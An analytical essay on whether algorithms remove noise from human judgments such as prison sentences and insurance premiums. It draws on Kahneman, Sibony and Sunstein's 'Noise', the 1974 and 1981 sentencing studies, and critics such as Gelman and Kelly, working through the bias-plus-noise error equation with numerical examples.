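# Whether algorithms remove noise from judgments, and what they leave behind

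## The claim that algorithms remove noise

In research on decisions, noise means unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree, as when two judges read the same file and pass very different sentences. In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, each read up to thirty case files over six weeks and wrote down the sentence they would have given. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports that sentences for one offender ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine, with a median of 10 years and a $50,000 fine. Twenty of the files represented the circuit's ordinary work, and in 16 of those the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison.

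Almost fifty years later Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argued in *Noise* that scatter like this is widespread in medicine, insurance, hiring and forecasting as well as the courts, and that organisations rarely notice it. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, Olivier Sibony teaches strategy at HEC Paris, and Cass Sunstein is a law professor at Harvard. One remedy they propose is to let an algorithm make the judgment. Sunstein's follow-up article on government agencies is subtitled "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias".

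### Judgment, noise, bias and algorithm

A judgment is an assessment that no exact rule settles, but on which competent judges should roughly agree. Examples are the length of a prison sentence, an insurance premium and a diagnosis. A "judge" here is anyone who makes such an assessment, in court or elsewhere. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on radiation oncology, paraphrases Kahneman and his co-authors as treating judgment as a kind of measurement with the human mind as the instrument. Disagreement counts as noise only when it is unwanted, so a difference between two critics over a film does not count. Sibony stressed the word "unwanted" when he told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that if two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong.

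Bias differs from noise. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), a newspaper essay, explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too heavy on average is biased. A scale that shows a different number each time the same person steps on it in quick succession is noisy, and a cheap scale is probably both. In this statistical sense, bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and noise is the variability of those errors. In everyday speech, "bias" can also mean discrimination. Discriminatory bias is systematic disadvantage to people because of their group, and it may or may not show up as an average error.

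Noise can be measured without knowing the correct answer. People who do not know their true weight cannot tell whether a scale reads heavy, but they can see its readings vary. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book, compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bullseye is not. Similarly, nobody knows the true sentence for a robbery, but anyone can measure how much judges' sentences differ.

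An algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into a judgment. The word covers four rather different things:

- A simple rule, such as "refuse a loan to anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income".
- A weighted formula, which scores several facts and adds the scores up.
- A trained model, which learns its rule from past examples instead of having someone write it by hand.
- A large language model (LLM), which is a trained model that produces text, so that a user can ask it for a judgment in words.

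The weighted formula can be very simple. Collins's blog post *Noise*, which predates the book of the same name, summarises the "reasoned rule" that Kahneman and three colleagues published in the Harvard Business Review. A lender can build one without data on who repaid. It picks six to eight facts that obviously bear on the outcome, counting assets and revenues in the applicant's favour and liabilities against. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each fact across last year's applications. It then converts each applicant's figures into standard scores (distances from the mean in standard deviations), which puts all the facts on one scale, and averages them into a summary score. Finally, it ranks the applications by this score and attaches actions to ranges of the ranking, perhaps a discount for the top 10% and a refusal for the bottom 30%.

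A trained model does need such data. Sunstein's favourite example, which he describes in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), is a bail model built by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It uses what a judge has at the bail hearing, such as the defendant's record and current charge, to predict whether the defendant will flee or offend. The book came out in May 2021, before chatbots reached the general public, but developers now routinely use language models as judges. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) treats juries of language models, which score the output of other models, as the same kind of arrangement as a hiring panel or a grant committee.

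### Level, pattern and occasion

System noise is all the noise in an organisation's judgments of the same cases. Its parts matter because they have different causes.

Level noise is the difference between judges in their average severity or generosity. Courts have harsh and lenient judges, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives a medical equivalent, an oncologist who consistently marks out larger areas for radiation than a colleague does. In the book's starkest case, American asylum cases were assigned to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%.

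Pattern noise is the variation that remains after accounting for each judge's average severity. It arises because judges also differ in which cases they treat severely. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, looking back on the 1974 experiment, noted that some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. Partridge and Eldridge thought that consistently severe or lenient judges contributed little to the disparity they found. Almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others.

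Such a difference is stable pattern noise if it lasts over time. Occasion noise is when the same judge would answer the same case differently on another day, because of mood, fatigue or the weather. According to the book, when software developers estimated on two separate days how many hours a task would take, their figures differed by 71% on average. Collins cites pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

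The parts combine by their squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each quantity is a standard deviation. The squares of standard deviations from separate sources add up, but the standard deviations themselves do not. If level noise were 3 years and pattern noise 4 years, system noise would be 5 years, not 7.

In a made-up example, Judge A gives 9 years for a robbery and 3 for a fraud, while Judge B gives 5 years for the robbery and 3 for the fraud. Judge A averages 6 years and Judge B averages 4, so each is 1 year from the overall average of 5, and level noise is 1 year. The robbery averages 7 years and the fraud 3. Adjusting these averages for each judge's severity predicts 8 years from A and 6 from B for the robbery, and 4 from A and 2 from B for the fraud. All four actual sentences differ from these predictions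 by 1 year, so pattern noise is also 1 year. System noise is the square root of 1 + 1, or about 1.4 years. The judges agree on the fraud only because A's general severity and relative softness on fraud cancel out.

Other writers use "bias" and "noise" differently. Arbuzov calls any stable tendency of a judge "bias" and keeps "noise" for variation between occasions. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a tendency to leniency as a bias. Kahneman and colleagues count one judge's leniency as level noise when the question is about the court as a whole, since a defendant does not choose which judge to face.

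### How a noise audit works

A noise audit measures how much several judges differ when they assess the same cases separately. The organisers first choose or write cases realistic enough for people to handle as they normally would at work. Every judge then gets identical material and works alone. In ordinary work, people often don't judge independently. Sibony gives the example of a group estimating next year's inflation. If the boss speaks first, everyone else moves towards the boss's number, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. Kahneman also thought the usual case conference was a wasted opportunity, because one person prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with. Organisers also ask managers how much disagreement they expect, so that they can compare the estimate with the result.

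In the method that Collins describes for scoring prices and other amounts, the organisers then divide the gap between two judges' figures by the average of the two. If one judge recommends $200 and the other $400, the gap is $200, the average is $300, and the score is about 67%. They repeat this for every possible pair and take the average or the median of the scores. The result is roughly the relative difference to expect between two members of staff picked at random.

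A single score of this kind combines all the noise. To split it, the organisers need each judge to assess several cases, as in the example of the robbery and the fraud. Separating occasion noise from stable pattern noise is more awkward, because the same judge must assess the same case twice without recognising it.

### The insurance audit

Kahneman came to the subject through an insurance company. In 2015 he and his colleagues gave 48 of its underwriters, the staff who decide what to charge for a policy, realistic summaries of the same risks and asked them to set premiums as they would in their jobs. Executives at the company expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference between pairs was 55%. At that difference, if two underwriters' quotes average $10,000, one asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750.

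Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the company had a very large noise problem and was completely unaware of it. This may be partly because underwriters seldom learn whether a premium was right. Kahneman thought they grow more confident anyway, mostly by agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

The disagreement seems to extend beyond one department. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by a median of 43%. Collins lists scores from 34% to 70% for ten kinds of decision at two financial firms, and more experienced staff were no more consistent. An investment firm that heard about this work asked its analysts to value one company from the same accounts and found an average gap of 44% between any two of them. These figures measure only disagreement. Nobody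 knew the correct premium, so the audit could not show how far the typical underwriter was from it, or in which direction.

### The federal judges

The second audit is older, and its published tables allow the full decomposition. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews of about ninety minutes with 264 active federal district judges in autumn 1979. The main analysis uses 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen cards describing invented offenders who had already been convicted, and named the prison time, supervised time and fine that the offender should actually serve or pay. The cards varied seven facts: robbery or fraud, the offender's age, criminal record, role as principal or accomplice, guilty plea or trial, the sum of money, and either the use of a weapon (for robbery) or membership of a criminal organisation (for fraud). The design balanced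 the extremes of each fact across the cards so the researchers could estimate the effect of each fact separately.

The average prison sentence across all cards and judges was 7 years. Kahneman and colleagues report in their newspaper essay that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave for the same crime differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

Clancy and colleagues split the variation in prison time into three shares. Differences between the cases account for 45%, which is the variation a court would want. Differences in the judges' average severity account for 21%, and this is level noise. The last 34% lies in interactions, mostly between particular judges and particular kinds of case, and this corresponds to pattern noise. The paper also lists a sum of squares for each source. Dividing these by the number of sentences, 208 × 16 = 3,328, turns the shares into years:

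| Source of variation in prison time | Share | Variance (years²) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| Level noise | 21% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Pattern noise | 34% | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| System noise (level and pattern together) | 55% | 18.6 | 4.3 |

Since 2.7² + 3.4² is about 4.3², the noise was about 4.3 years on an average sentence of 7 years. More than half of the variation in prison time had to do with who was judging. The judges agreed more on prison time than on any other part of the sentence. The facts of the case explained 4% of the variation in fines and 1% of the variation in supervised time.

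The book's sixth chapter gives a smaller standard deviation, 3.4 years, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Noise*. Part of the gap may come from averaging the standard deviations of the cases instead of taking the square root of their average variance. In the made-up example, the standard deviation is 2 years for the robbery and 0 for the fraud. These average to 1, while the square root of the average variance is 1.4. Averaging the standard deviations never gives the larger number and usually gives the smaller one. Whether this explains the whole difference is unclear. The 4.3 follows directly from the 1981 table, and on either figure the choice of judge makes a difference of years.

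No judge saw the same card twice, so the study cannot separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. But about 23 of the 34 points of pattern noise come from judges giving different weight to six facts, and half of those 23 come from one fact, whether the crime was robbery or fraud. That looks like lasting disagreement about how serious white-collar crime is. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, though, because random variation in a judge's decisions over sixteen cards can look like a preference.

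Invented cases are the obvious weakness in this evidence. Clancy and colleagues warned that a card with seven facts holds less than a real file, and asked readers to treat their numbers as indicators of disagreement rather than precise measures. Kahneman and colleagues argue that real courtrooms must be noisier, since real cases are more complicated. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suspects that hypothetical cases instead exaggerate noise, because a busy judge with nothing at stake may skim them and the researcher then records inattention as inconsistency. According to Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided this problem in a December 2025 paper by using Poland's judicial examination. Several hundred candidates spend six hours sentencing one offender from a detailed file, and their careers depend on the result. For one offender, 54% of the candidates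 chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Exam candidates are not experienced judges, but carelessness is unlikely to explain that much disagreement. The 1974 judges worked mostly from real probation reports rather than invented cases, with only names and other identifying details changed.

### The argument in six steps

From findings like these the three authors move to algorithms. Sunstein develops the same line for public agencies in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

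1. Human judgments are noisy.
2. Noise adds to error whatever the bias.
3. An algorithm gives the same output for the same input.
4. So replacing people with an algorithm removes the noise.
5. The algorithm's bias is no worse than people's, or else someone can find it and correct it.
6. So replacing people with an algorithm reduces error.

The audits support the first step. The second rests on the point that mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel. An insurer that overprices one policy and underprices another by the same amount has made two mistakes, even though its average error is zero. The error equation expresses this by setting mean squared error equal to bias squared plus noise squared.

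They treat the third step as true almost by definition. Kahneman told Frueh that an algorithm given the same problem twice will give the same answer, and counted this as one of its major advantages over human judgment. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that with an algorithm there is no mood, no hot day in court and no difference between one person's view and another's, "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". Sunstein also sees a legal benefit in the fourth step, because an agency that eliminates noise stops treating similar people unequally.

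Most of the detailed reasoning concerns bias. Kahneman told Frueh he was optimistic because an algorithm's faults are easier to fix than a person's once someone has spotted them. They are also easier to spot, because noise makes the biases of human judges harder to see and algorithms have no noise. Sunstein adds that algorithms can counteract the errors caused by mental shortcuts because they rely on statistical predictors instead. His main example is the bail model, which he says does better than judges because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy".

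None of the three claims that algorithms are free of bias. Kahneman's example was a model that predicts crime from arrests. Because arrests are racially skewed, the predictions would be too, and Kahneman blamed the people who had defined the problem that way. Sunstein grants that algorithms can encode or perpetuate discrimination, through their inputs or through what someone asks them to predict, and limits his hopes to "properly constructed" ones. The book also does not call algorithms a universal substitute for human judgment, a restraint that Dhar found excessive.

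Critics contest every one of the six steps, including the two that look like plain logic.

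## How noise differs from bias

Step 2 of the argument, that noise adds to error whatever the bias, rests on a few lines of sound algebra. The conclusions people draw from the algebra are open to doubt, because it assumes one particular way of measuring error, and because the same error can be bias or noise depending on whose judgments are averaged.

### The equation for one case

If a fraud deserves 5 years in prison and three judges give it 4, 6 and 8, their errors are −1, +1 and +3 years. The average error, 1 year, is the bias. Subtracting the bias from each error leaves −2, 0 and +2 years, the judges' distances from the average sentence of 6 years. Distances from an average always add up to zero.

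Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Each judge's error is the bias b plus that judge's own distance d, and its square is:

(b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

Averaging over the judges leaves b² as it is. It turns d² into the square of the noise, because noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. It wipes out 2bd, because the distances average zero. That gives the error equation:

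mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average about 3.7. Bias squared is 1, and noise squared is the average of 4, 0 and 4, or about 2.7.

The derivation holds even if the judgments don't follow a bell curve and the judges don't work independently. Each d is a distance from the judges' average, so the right answer affects only the bias, and a noise audit doesn't require it. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that the equation was "completely trivial" but extremely important. Everyone already accepts that bias is a big problem, and the equation gives noise the same weight.

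The book describes a fictional company, GoodSell, whose forecasts are 10% too high on average and also have noise of 10%. One manager wants to reduce the noise, while her boss wants to measure the bias first. Halving either one cuts the mean squared error from 200 to 125. Halving the noise also raises the share of forecasts that are too high from 84% to 98%, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that this share is not a measure of bias. The average error is still 10%, and the worst forecasts are closer to the truth.

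They call bias and noise independent, meaning that the benefit of removing a given amount of noise does not depend on how much bias there is. A remedy for noise can still change the bias, so at the end of the chapter they add that procedures that reduce noise improve predictions "as long as they do not increase bias to a larger extent". This condition is important when an algorithm replaces people, because that can change both noise and bias at once.

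### Several cases and a third term

Courts and insurers handle many different cases, so Kahneman and colleagues extend the equation by applying it to each case separately and averaging the results. This is correct, but the average of the squared biases is usually larger than the square of the average bias, and the difference is a third source of error.

The two made-up judges from the first section can illustrate it. Suppose that the robbery deserves 6 years and the fraud 4.

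| | Robbery | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sentence (years) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average of the two judges | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Average error | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The four errors are +3, −1, −1 and −1, so the mean squared error is 3. Noise squared is 2, as before. The average bias is zero. The missing 1 comes from the bottom row: the two judges together are a year too harsh on robbery and a year too soft on fraud. For want of a standard name, call this shared case error, meaning the errors that the judges have in common on particular kinds of case, after subtracting the overall bias. For many cases the equation becomes:

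mean squared error = average bias² + shared case error² + noise²

Finding shared case error requires comparing judgments with right answers separately for each kind of case. The two usual checks miss it. A noise audit misses it because the judges agree, and comparing the average sentence with the right average misses it because the errors on robbery and fraud cancel.

A model that replaces both judges with the average of their sentences for each type of crime would give 7 years for every robbery and 3 for every fraud. This removes the noise and reduces the squared error from 3 to 1. The model keeps all of the shared case error, which accounts for the remaining 1.

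Kahneman and colleagues write that this term, the variance of biases across cases, is an important source of error and unfairness, and that it is, confusingly, what people often mean by "bias". They then set it aside. In analysing the 1981 sentencing study, they treat the average of the 208 judges' sentences for each card as the just sentence, while granting that the assumption is false. This makes average bias and shared case error zero by definition, which is fine for measuring noise, but the study can't be used to compare the size of noise with that of the other two.

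Bail decisions provide a real example. In his piece for the Blog of the APA, Sunstein attributes part of the judges' poor performance to Current Offense Bias, which means giving the current charge too much weight. Judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. Because these mistakes run in opposite directions, an average over all defendants would hide much of them. They are not noise either, since Sunstein finds the trouble with the highest-risk cases across the whole population of judges. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, 2023) adds Mugshot Bias, also among judges, and two biases among doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks, Current Symptom Bias and Demographic Bias. Sunstein thinks algorithms may help discover others that nobody has named yet.

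The bail model predicts whether the defendant will flee or offend, so it can differ from the judges where they are wrong. A model that predicted the judges' decisions would also learn their Current Offense Bias.

### How much bias a noise-free algorithm can afford

The error equation gives the largest bias a noise-free algorithm can have and still match the accuracy of human judges. Suppose that federal judges have a bias of 1 year (an invented figure) and noise of 3.4 years (the book's figure). Their mean squared error is 1² + 3.4² = 12.56. The algorithm's mean squared error is its bias squared, so it does better if its bias is below the square root of 12.56, or about 3.5 years. If the judges' noise is 4.3 years, as the 1981 table implies, the limit rises to about 4.4 years.

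By this test, an algorithm that added three years to every sentence would beat the judges, even though the average sentence was only seven years. The test also explains the enthusiasm for simple rules, which don't have to be very good to beat judges whose sentences vary this much.

The figure of 3.5 years assumes that the algorithm misses every case by the same amount. If its errors differ between kinds of case, those differences count too, so an algorithm can be terrible even with no noise and no average bias. For example, if the average sentence for each of the sixteen cards is the right one, a rule that gives every offender 7 years, whatever the crime, has no average bias. Its squared error is the variance between the cards, 14.9. The squared error of the 208 federal judges is their system noise squared, 18.6, so the rule is still more accurate than they are.

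The average sentences ran from 1 year for the mildest card to 15.3 for the most serious, and the rule would give both offenders 7. Nobody would want a court that sentenced this way. The comparison does reflect badly on the judges, but it also shows a weakness of squared error, which measures how far sentences are from the right ones and ignores whether worse crimes get longer sentences. Most people would regard that as the least a court should manage.

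### Decisions with a cut-off

Squaring the errors was a choice, and it makes large errors count for much more than small ones. Kahneman and colleagues point out that cutting an error from 11 cm to 10 cm reduces the squared error 21 times as much as cutting one from 1 cm to nothing. They think this weighting is right for predictions, and that people's intuitive preference for a perfect hit is almost the reverse of what it should be.

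The equation is limited to "purely predictive judgments". An engineer who overestimates the load a lift can carry may kill people, while one who underestimates it wastes money. For someone catching a train, being one minute late is as bad as being five minutes late. The proposed solution is to make an accurate prediction first, then a decision that takes values and costs into account. The engineer calculates the maximum load neutrally and then chooses a safety margin.

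Noise and bias do not always affect decisions independently. Collins says that a biased decision with little noise will always be wrong, while a biased and noisy one "might occasionally get lucky". For a yes/no decision, being right occasionally can matter more than squared error.

Suppose a court's policy is to detain anyone whose risk of offending is above 0.5. A defendant's true risk is 0.45, so the right decision is release. The judges' estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The cutoff is half a standard deviation below that average, so about 69% of the estimates are above it and lead to wrongful detention. If a noise-free model that always estimates 0.55 replaces the judges, the mean squared error halves, from 0.02 to 0.01, but the defendant's chance of wrongful detention rises from 69% to 100%.

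If the judges' estimates average 0.48 instead, with the same scatter, about 42% of them are above 0.5. A noise-free model that always estimates 0.48 releases the defendant every time, so removing the noise removes every error.

Removing noise turns a majority into unanimity, so it reduces errors when the average judgment falls on the right side of the line and adds them when it falls on the wrong side. A court has both sorts of defendant. If 80 out of 100 are like the one at 0.48 and 20 are like the one at 0.55, the judges make about 47 wrong decisions and the model makes 20. At these error rates, the model makes fewer errors unless more than about 58% of defendants are on the wrong side. This is a fairly strong argument for removing noise, since average judgments are presumably right more often than not. But the model gets all 20 defendants like the one at 0.55 wrong, and shared case error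 determines who they are.

More generally, removing the scatter around a fixed average cannot raise the expected harm if each extra unit of error does at least as much harm as the one before. Squared error and distance from the right answer both meet this condition. It can also hold when overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A good forecaster then aims low, but scatter around that lower estimate is still harmful. The guarantee doesn't hold when harm jumps at a threshold and then stays flat, as with a missed train or a wrongful detention.

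### Three meanings of "bias"

So far "bias" has meant average error. Kahneman told Nesterak that the word also refers to a psychological mechanism that explains why a person tends to make one mistake rather than another. This is cognitive bias, which Kahneman studied for most of his career. Discriminatory bias is a third meaning, which Sunstein treats separately from cognitive bias in his article on agencies.

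Statistical bias and cognitive bias overlap, but they are not the same. A bathroom scale can have a statistical bias with no psychological cause, and a cognitive bias often produces noise. Suppose every judge is swayed by the first number mentioned in court. If prosecutors always ask for a high sentence, the court's sentences will be too long on average. If one prosecutor opens with 12 years and another with 3, the same cognitive bias will instead make sentences vary in similar cases.

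Discrimination can also leave the average unchanged. If a court adds a year to the sentences of one group and takes a year off those of another group of the same size, its average bias is zero. If every judge does this, the discrimination is entirely shared case error. Conversely, a court that adds a year to every sentence has a statistical bias but treats the groups alike.

Kahneman moves between these meanings in the interview. He says people can recognise bias in a single decision, such as rejecting a woman for a job because she is a woman, whereas noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can find in any one judgment. This contrast holds if "bias" means a known cause, but not if it means the bias in the error equation. One judgment yields one error, and nobody can divide that error into b and d without other judgments.

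Philosophers have tried to say what the uses of "bias" have in common. In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly (2022) defends what he calls the norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly allows for a neutral sense, as when a coin departs from even odds, and a critical sense, as when a referee departs from the norm of impartiality. Berker (2025) rejects the separate neutral sense in *Comments on Kelly*.

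The word "systematic" in the definition of bias excludes noise, but in ordinary speech a single random error can also be called biased. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his own philosophical work and getting one that greatly exaggerates its importance. He calls this a biased outcome of an unbiased process. In the error equation, a single random error like this would be noise.

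On Kelly's account, the word "biased" is also incomplete until someone names the standard. An algorithm can meet the standard of treating identical cases identically and still fall far short of the standard of accuracy. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011) similarly objects in *The bias-variance tradeoff* that bias depends on the true value of the thing being estimated, which nobody knows. A sales forecast can eventually be checked against actual sales, but the true value for a prison sentence never becomes known. Someone who thinks 7 years is far too harsh for the average card will call the federal judges biased, while someone who thinks it is about right will see only noise. Kelly discusses how accusations of bias depend in this way on the accuser's own opinions.

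### One judge's bias is the court's noise

A judge who is always harsh on one kind of defendant departs systematically from a standard, and so is biased on Kelly's account or any other. If other judges in the court lean the other way, the same harshness is also stable pattern noise.

In the table above, Judge A averages 6 years and Judge B 4, against a right average of 5, so A has a bias of +1 and B of −1. The court's bias is 0 and its level noise is 1. By the same algebra that produced the error equation, the average of the judges' squared biases always equals the court's squared bias plus its squared level noise (here, 1 = 0 + 1), so the total error is the same either way. Dhar, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, writes that level noise "arises from bias", which is accurate if the bias is the judges' and wrong if it is the court's.

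The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Kahneman and colleagues report from the 1981 study that judges in the American South gave significantly longer sentences than judges elsewhere. This difference contributes to level noise among federal judges as a whole, but for a defendant in Georgia it is a bias relative to the national average. An algorithm trained separately for each region would remove the noise within each region and leave the difference between regions. Whether such algorithms "eliminate noise" therefore depends on the size of the system being considered.

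Gelman makes a similar point using probability. In *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), a blog post attacking the book, he says he prefers the term "variation" to "noise". In the comments, he calls something pure noise only if nothing measurable beforehand helps to predict it. By that definition, a judge's decision is pure noise to somebody who knows nothing about the judge, but not to anyone who can partly predict it from the judge's record.

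Gelman's main complaint in the post was about the book's claim that causation implies correlation. He cited Rachael Meager's counterexample of a driver who presses the accelerator harder on a hill to hold the speed steady. The pedal affects the speed, yet the two show no correlation. Kahneman replied in the comments that he had written the sentence himself, about a study in which over 100 teams tried to predict what would happen to fragile families, and the best model explained under 5% of the variation in evictions. He later proposed "causation implies prediction" instead, which Gelman did not accept either. Gelman seems to be right about the sentence, but it has no bearing on the error equation, and he admitted he was reacting to the book's title, an interview and one technical error.

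The distinction between bias and noise is relative to a group of judges, but the organisation doesn't get to choose that group at will. Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors mainly look at organisations that want to speak "with one voice". In the 2018 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), he located noise especially among people who are supposed to be interchangeable. This suggests that the relevant group is everyone who might have received the case. A client of an insurance company could have got any of its underwriters, so the differences between them are a matter of chance for the client, however settled each underwriter's habits are. The distinction also guides the remedy, since a court whose judges all err in the same direction needs to move its average, while one whose judges err in different directions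 needs to bring them closer together.

Noise is not simply chance. Kahneman described it as "just randomness" in the 2018 interview, but the book says more carefully that judges' patterns are not mere chance.

### Discrimination that counts as noise

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a Michigan Law Review notice by a recent graduate of Michigan's law school, describes Kahneman and colleagues' book as treating societal bias as part of statistical bias, separate from noise. The reviewer sees no clear reason why some people's prejudices could not be stable pattern noise, and gives caste as an example. In the United States, caste discrimination probably comes from the minority of people who know how to tell someone's caste, and most managers could not discriminate in this way if they wanted to.

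For example, suppose that 10 managers out of 100 take 10 points off the rating of any lower-caste applicant and the other 90 rate everyone correctly. The average error for these applicants is −1 point. Their mean squared error is 10, of which bias squared is 1 and noise squared is 9. By the book's definition, nine tenths of this error is noise, even though all of it comes from discrimination.

Kahneman and colleagues could rightly answer that their equation counts the full error, whether it is called noise or bias, and that any measure that brings the 10 managers into line with the rest reduces both noise and discrimination. An audit could also identify the prejudiced managers if it included pairs of applications that differed only in signs of caste. Noise reduction is therefore more useful against prejudice than the book suggests. But an organisation that took "noise" to mean harmless inconsistency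 would misunderstand what it had found. How it removes the noise also matters. A model trained to reproduce the average rating would take 1 point off every lower-caste applicant, which would cut the squared error from 10 to 1. Instead of a one-in-ten chance of meeting a prejudiced manager, each of these applicants would face a small but certain penalty, and those less than a point above the hiring line would always be rejected.

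### Lowering noise by raising bias

The reviewer also objects to the assumption that noise and bias are independent. A trained model that has absorbed irregularities in its data may reproduce them consistently. The reviewer argues that one could call such a model noiseless, but that it would have reduced noise in exchange for more statistical bias, so the two would not be independent. (Whether trained models really are noiseless is a separate question.) The reviewer's example is a sentencing model that learns only from the harshest judges.

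This criticism doesn't refute the equation. Bias and noise are independent in the sense that their squares add up, so one can grow while the other shrinks. But it is a good criticism of the argument for algorithms, because the move from removing noise in step 4 to having less error in step 6 depends entirely on step 5.

The break-even test shows roughly how unrepresentative the training data would have to be for a model to do worse than the judges. If the average sentence in the 1981 figures is right, and the judges' severity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.7 years, the harshest fifth of judges are on average about 3.8 years too severe. A model that copied their severity but was otherwise right about each case would have a squared error of about 14, still below the judges' 18.6. The harshest tenth are about 4.7 years too severe, which would give the model a squared error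 of about 22, worse than the judges'. So a moderately unrepresentative sample would not make the algorithm worse than the judges on squared error, but an extreme one would. By this measure, a model that made every sentence 3.8 years too long would still be an improvement, which seems strange by any other standard.

Statisticians often trade one kind of error for the other. In *The bias-variance tradeoff*, Gelman describes a researcher who wants to know how well a treatment works for white men aged 45 to 50. Using only those men gives an unbiased estimate, but one that varies a great deal because it rests on little data. Using everyone in the experiment gives a steadier estimate, but it may be biased if the effect differs by age or sex. Variance here means how much the estimate would change with a fresh set of data, not how much judges disagree. But judgments can also be made steadier by ignoring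 particulars, and the rule of 7 years for everyone ignores all of them.

### From scattered errors to one leaning

When a single algorithm replaces many judges, it must settle every question on which they differed. If half of the judges think fraud is worse than robbery and half think the opposite, the algorithm will adopt one ranking or a compromise and apply it to everybody. The judges' pattern noise disappears if the algorithm's answer is right, and otherwise turns into bias or shared case error. The judges' average is often a good answer, but training on their decisions does not guarantee that the algorithm will reach it, as the sample of harsh judges illustrates. Where the average is itself wrong, the error now affects every person in the same position.

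People can fight a uniform bias more easily than a scattered one. The Michigan notice suggests that an algorithm's consistency may turn noisy human judgments into a pattern that a court can recognise. Its example is Wal-Mart v. Dukes, the 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a class action over pay and promotion, partly because the plaintiffs could not statistically demonstrate a "common direction" in how managers had used their discretion. If one algorithm had set the pay, finding a common direction would have been much easier. Kahneman and colleagues make a related point about GoodSell, where reducing noise makes the bias "impossible to miss", so the company will deal with it next.

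GoodSell, however, can compare its forecasts with its actual sales, see that they are 10% too high, and lower them accordingly. A company can likewise use its pay records to compare what it pays men and women. Courts have no such figures for the right length of a sentence. If an algorithm gave every robber two years too many, its sentences for similar robberies would still agree, and a noise audit would find no noise. Disagreement among the judges it replaced was at least a sign that some of them had to be wrong.

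## When differences between judges are not errors

If two forecasters disagree about next quarter's sales, at least one of them is wrong, and the sales figures will eventually show which. But two judges who disagree about a robber's sentence may both have read the file correctly and applied the law, and no later event will settle the matter. In the first step of the argument for algorithms, disagreement counts as noise only if it is unwanted, so anyone making the argument has to explain why the judges' disagreement is unwanted when nobody can show that either made a mistake.

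### Predictive and evaluative judgments

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish predictive judgments from evaluative ones. A predictive judgment aims at a true value, such as next year's growth or the illness a patient already has. An evaluative judgment rates how good or serious something is, or weighs one consideration against another. Prison sentences, essay grades and ice-skating scores are evaluative. Hiring involves both, since an employer predicts how well an applicant will do in the first year but makes an evaluation when choosing between a reliable applicant and a brilliant one who may soon leave.

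Whether a judgment has a true value is a separate question from whether anyone can find it. Kahneman and colleagues gave 115 MBA students a profile of an invented executive and asked how likely he was to last two years as head of a regional financial firm. The answers ran from 10% to 95%. Nobody can check them because the man does not exist, and even for a real person, a single outcome could not confirm an estimate of 70%. The estimates are still predictions, because researchers can check such forecasts in bulk. If the forecasts are accurate, about 70 of every 100 candidates rated at 70% should last the two years. Prison sentences can't be checked this way, because a thousand sentences of 7 years are no better evidence than one that 7 years is right. A court could find out whether longer sentences reduce reoffending, but deciding how much that should count against what the offender deserves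 requires another evaluation.

The error equation needs a true value, and the book concedes that it "does not apply to evaluative judgments". Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, calls this concession small print that undermines the book's leading example. If a crime has no correct sentence, it is unclear what the judges' differing sentences are missing. Any squared error for a court's sentences, such as the 18.6 for the judges in the 1981 study, therefore depends on somebody's opinion of the right sentence.

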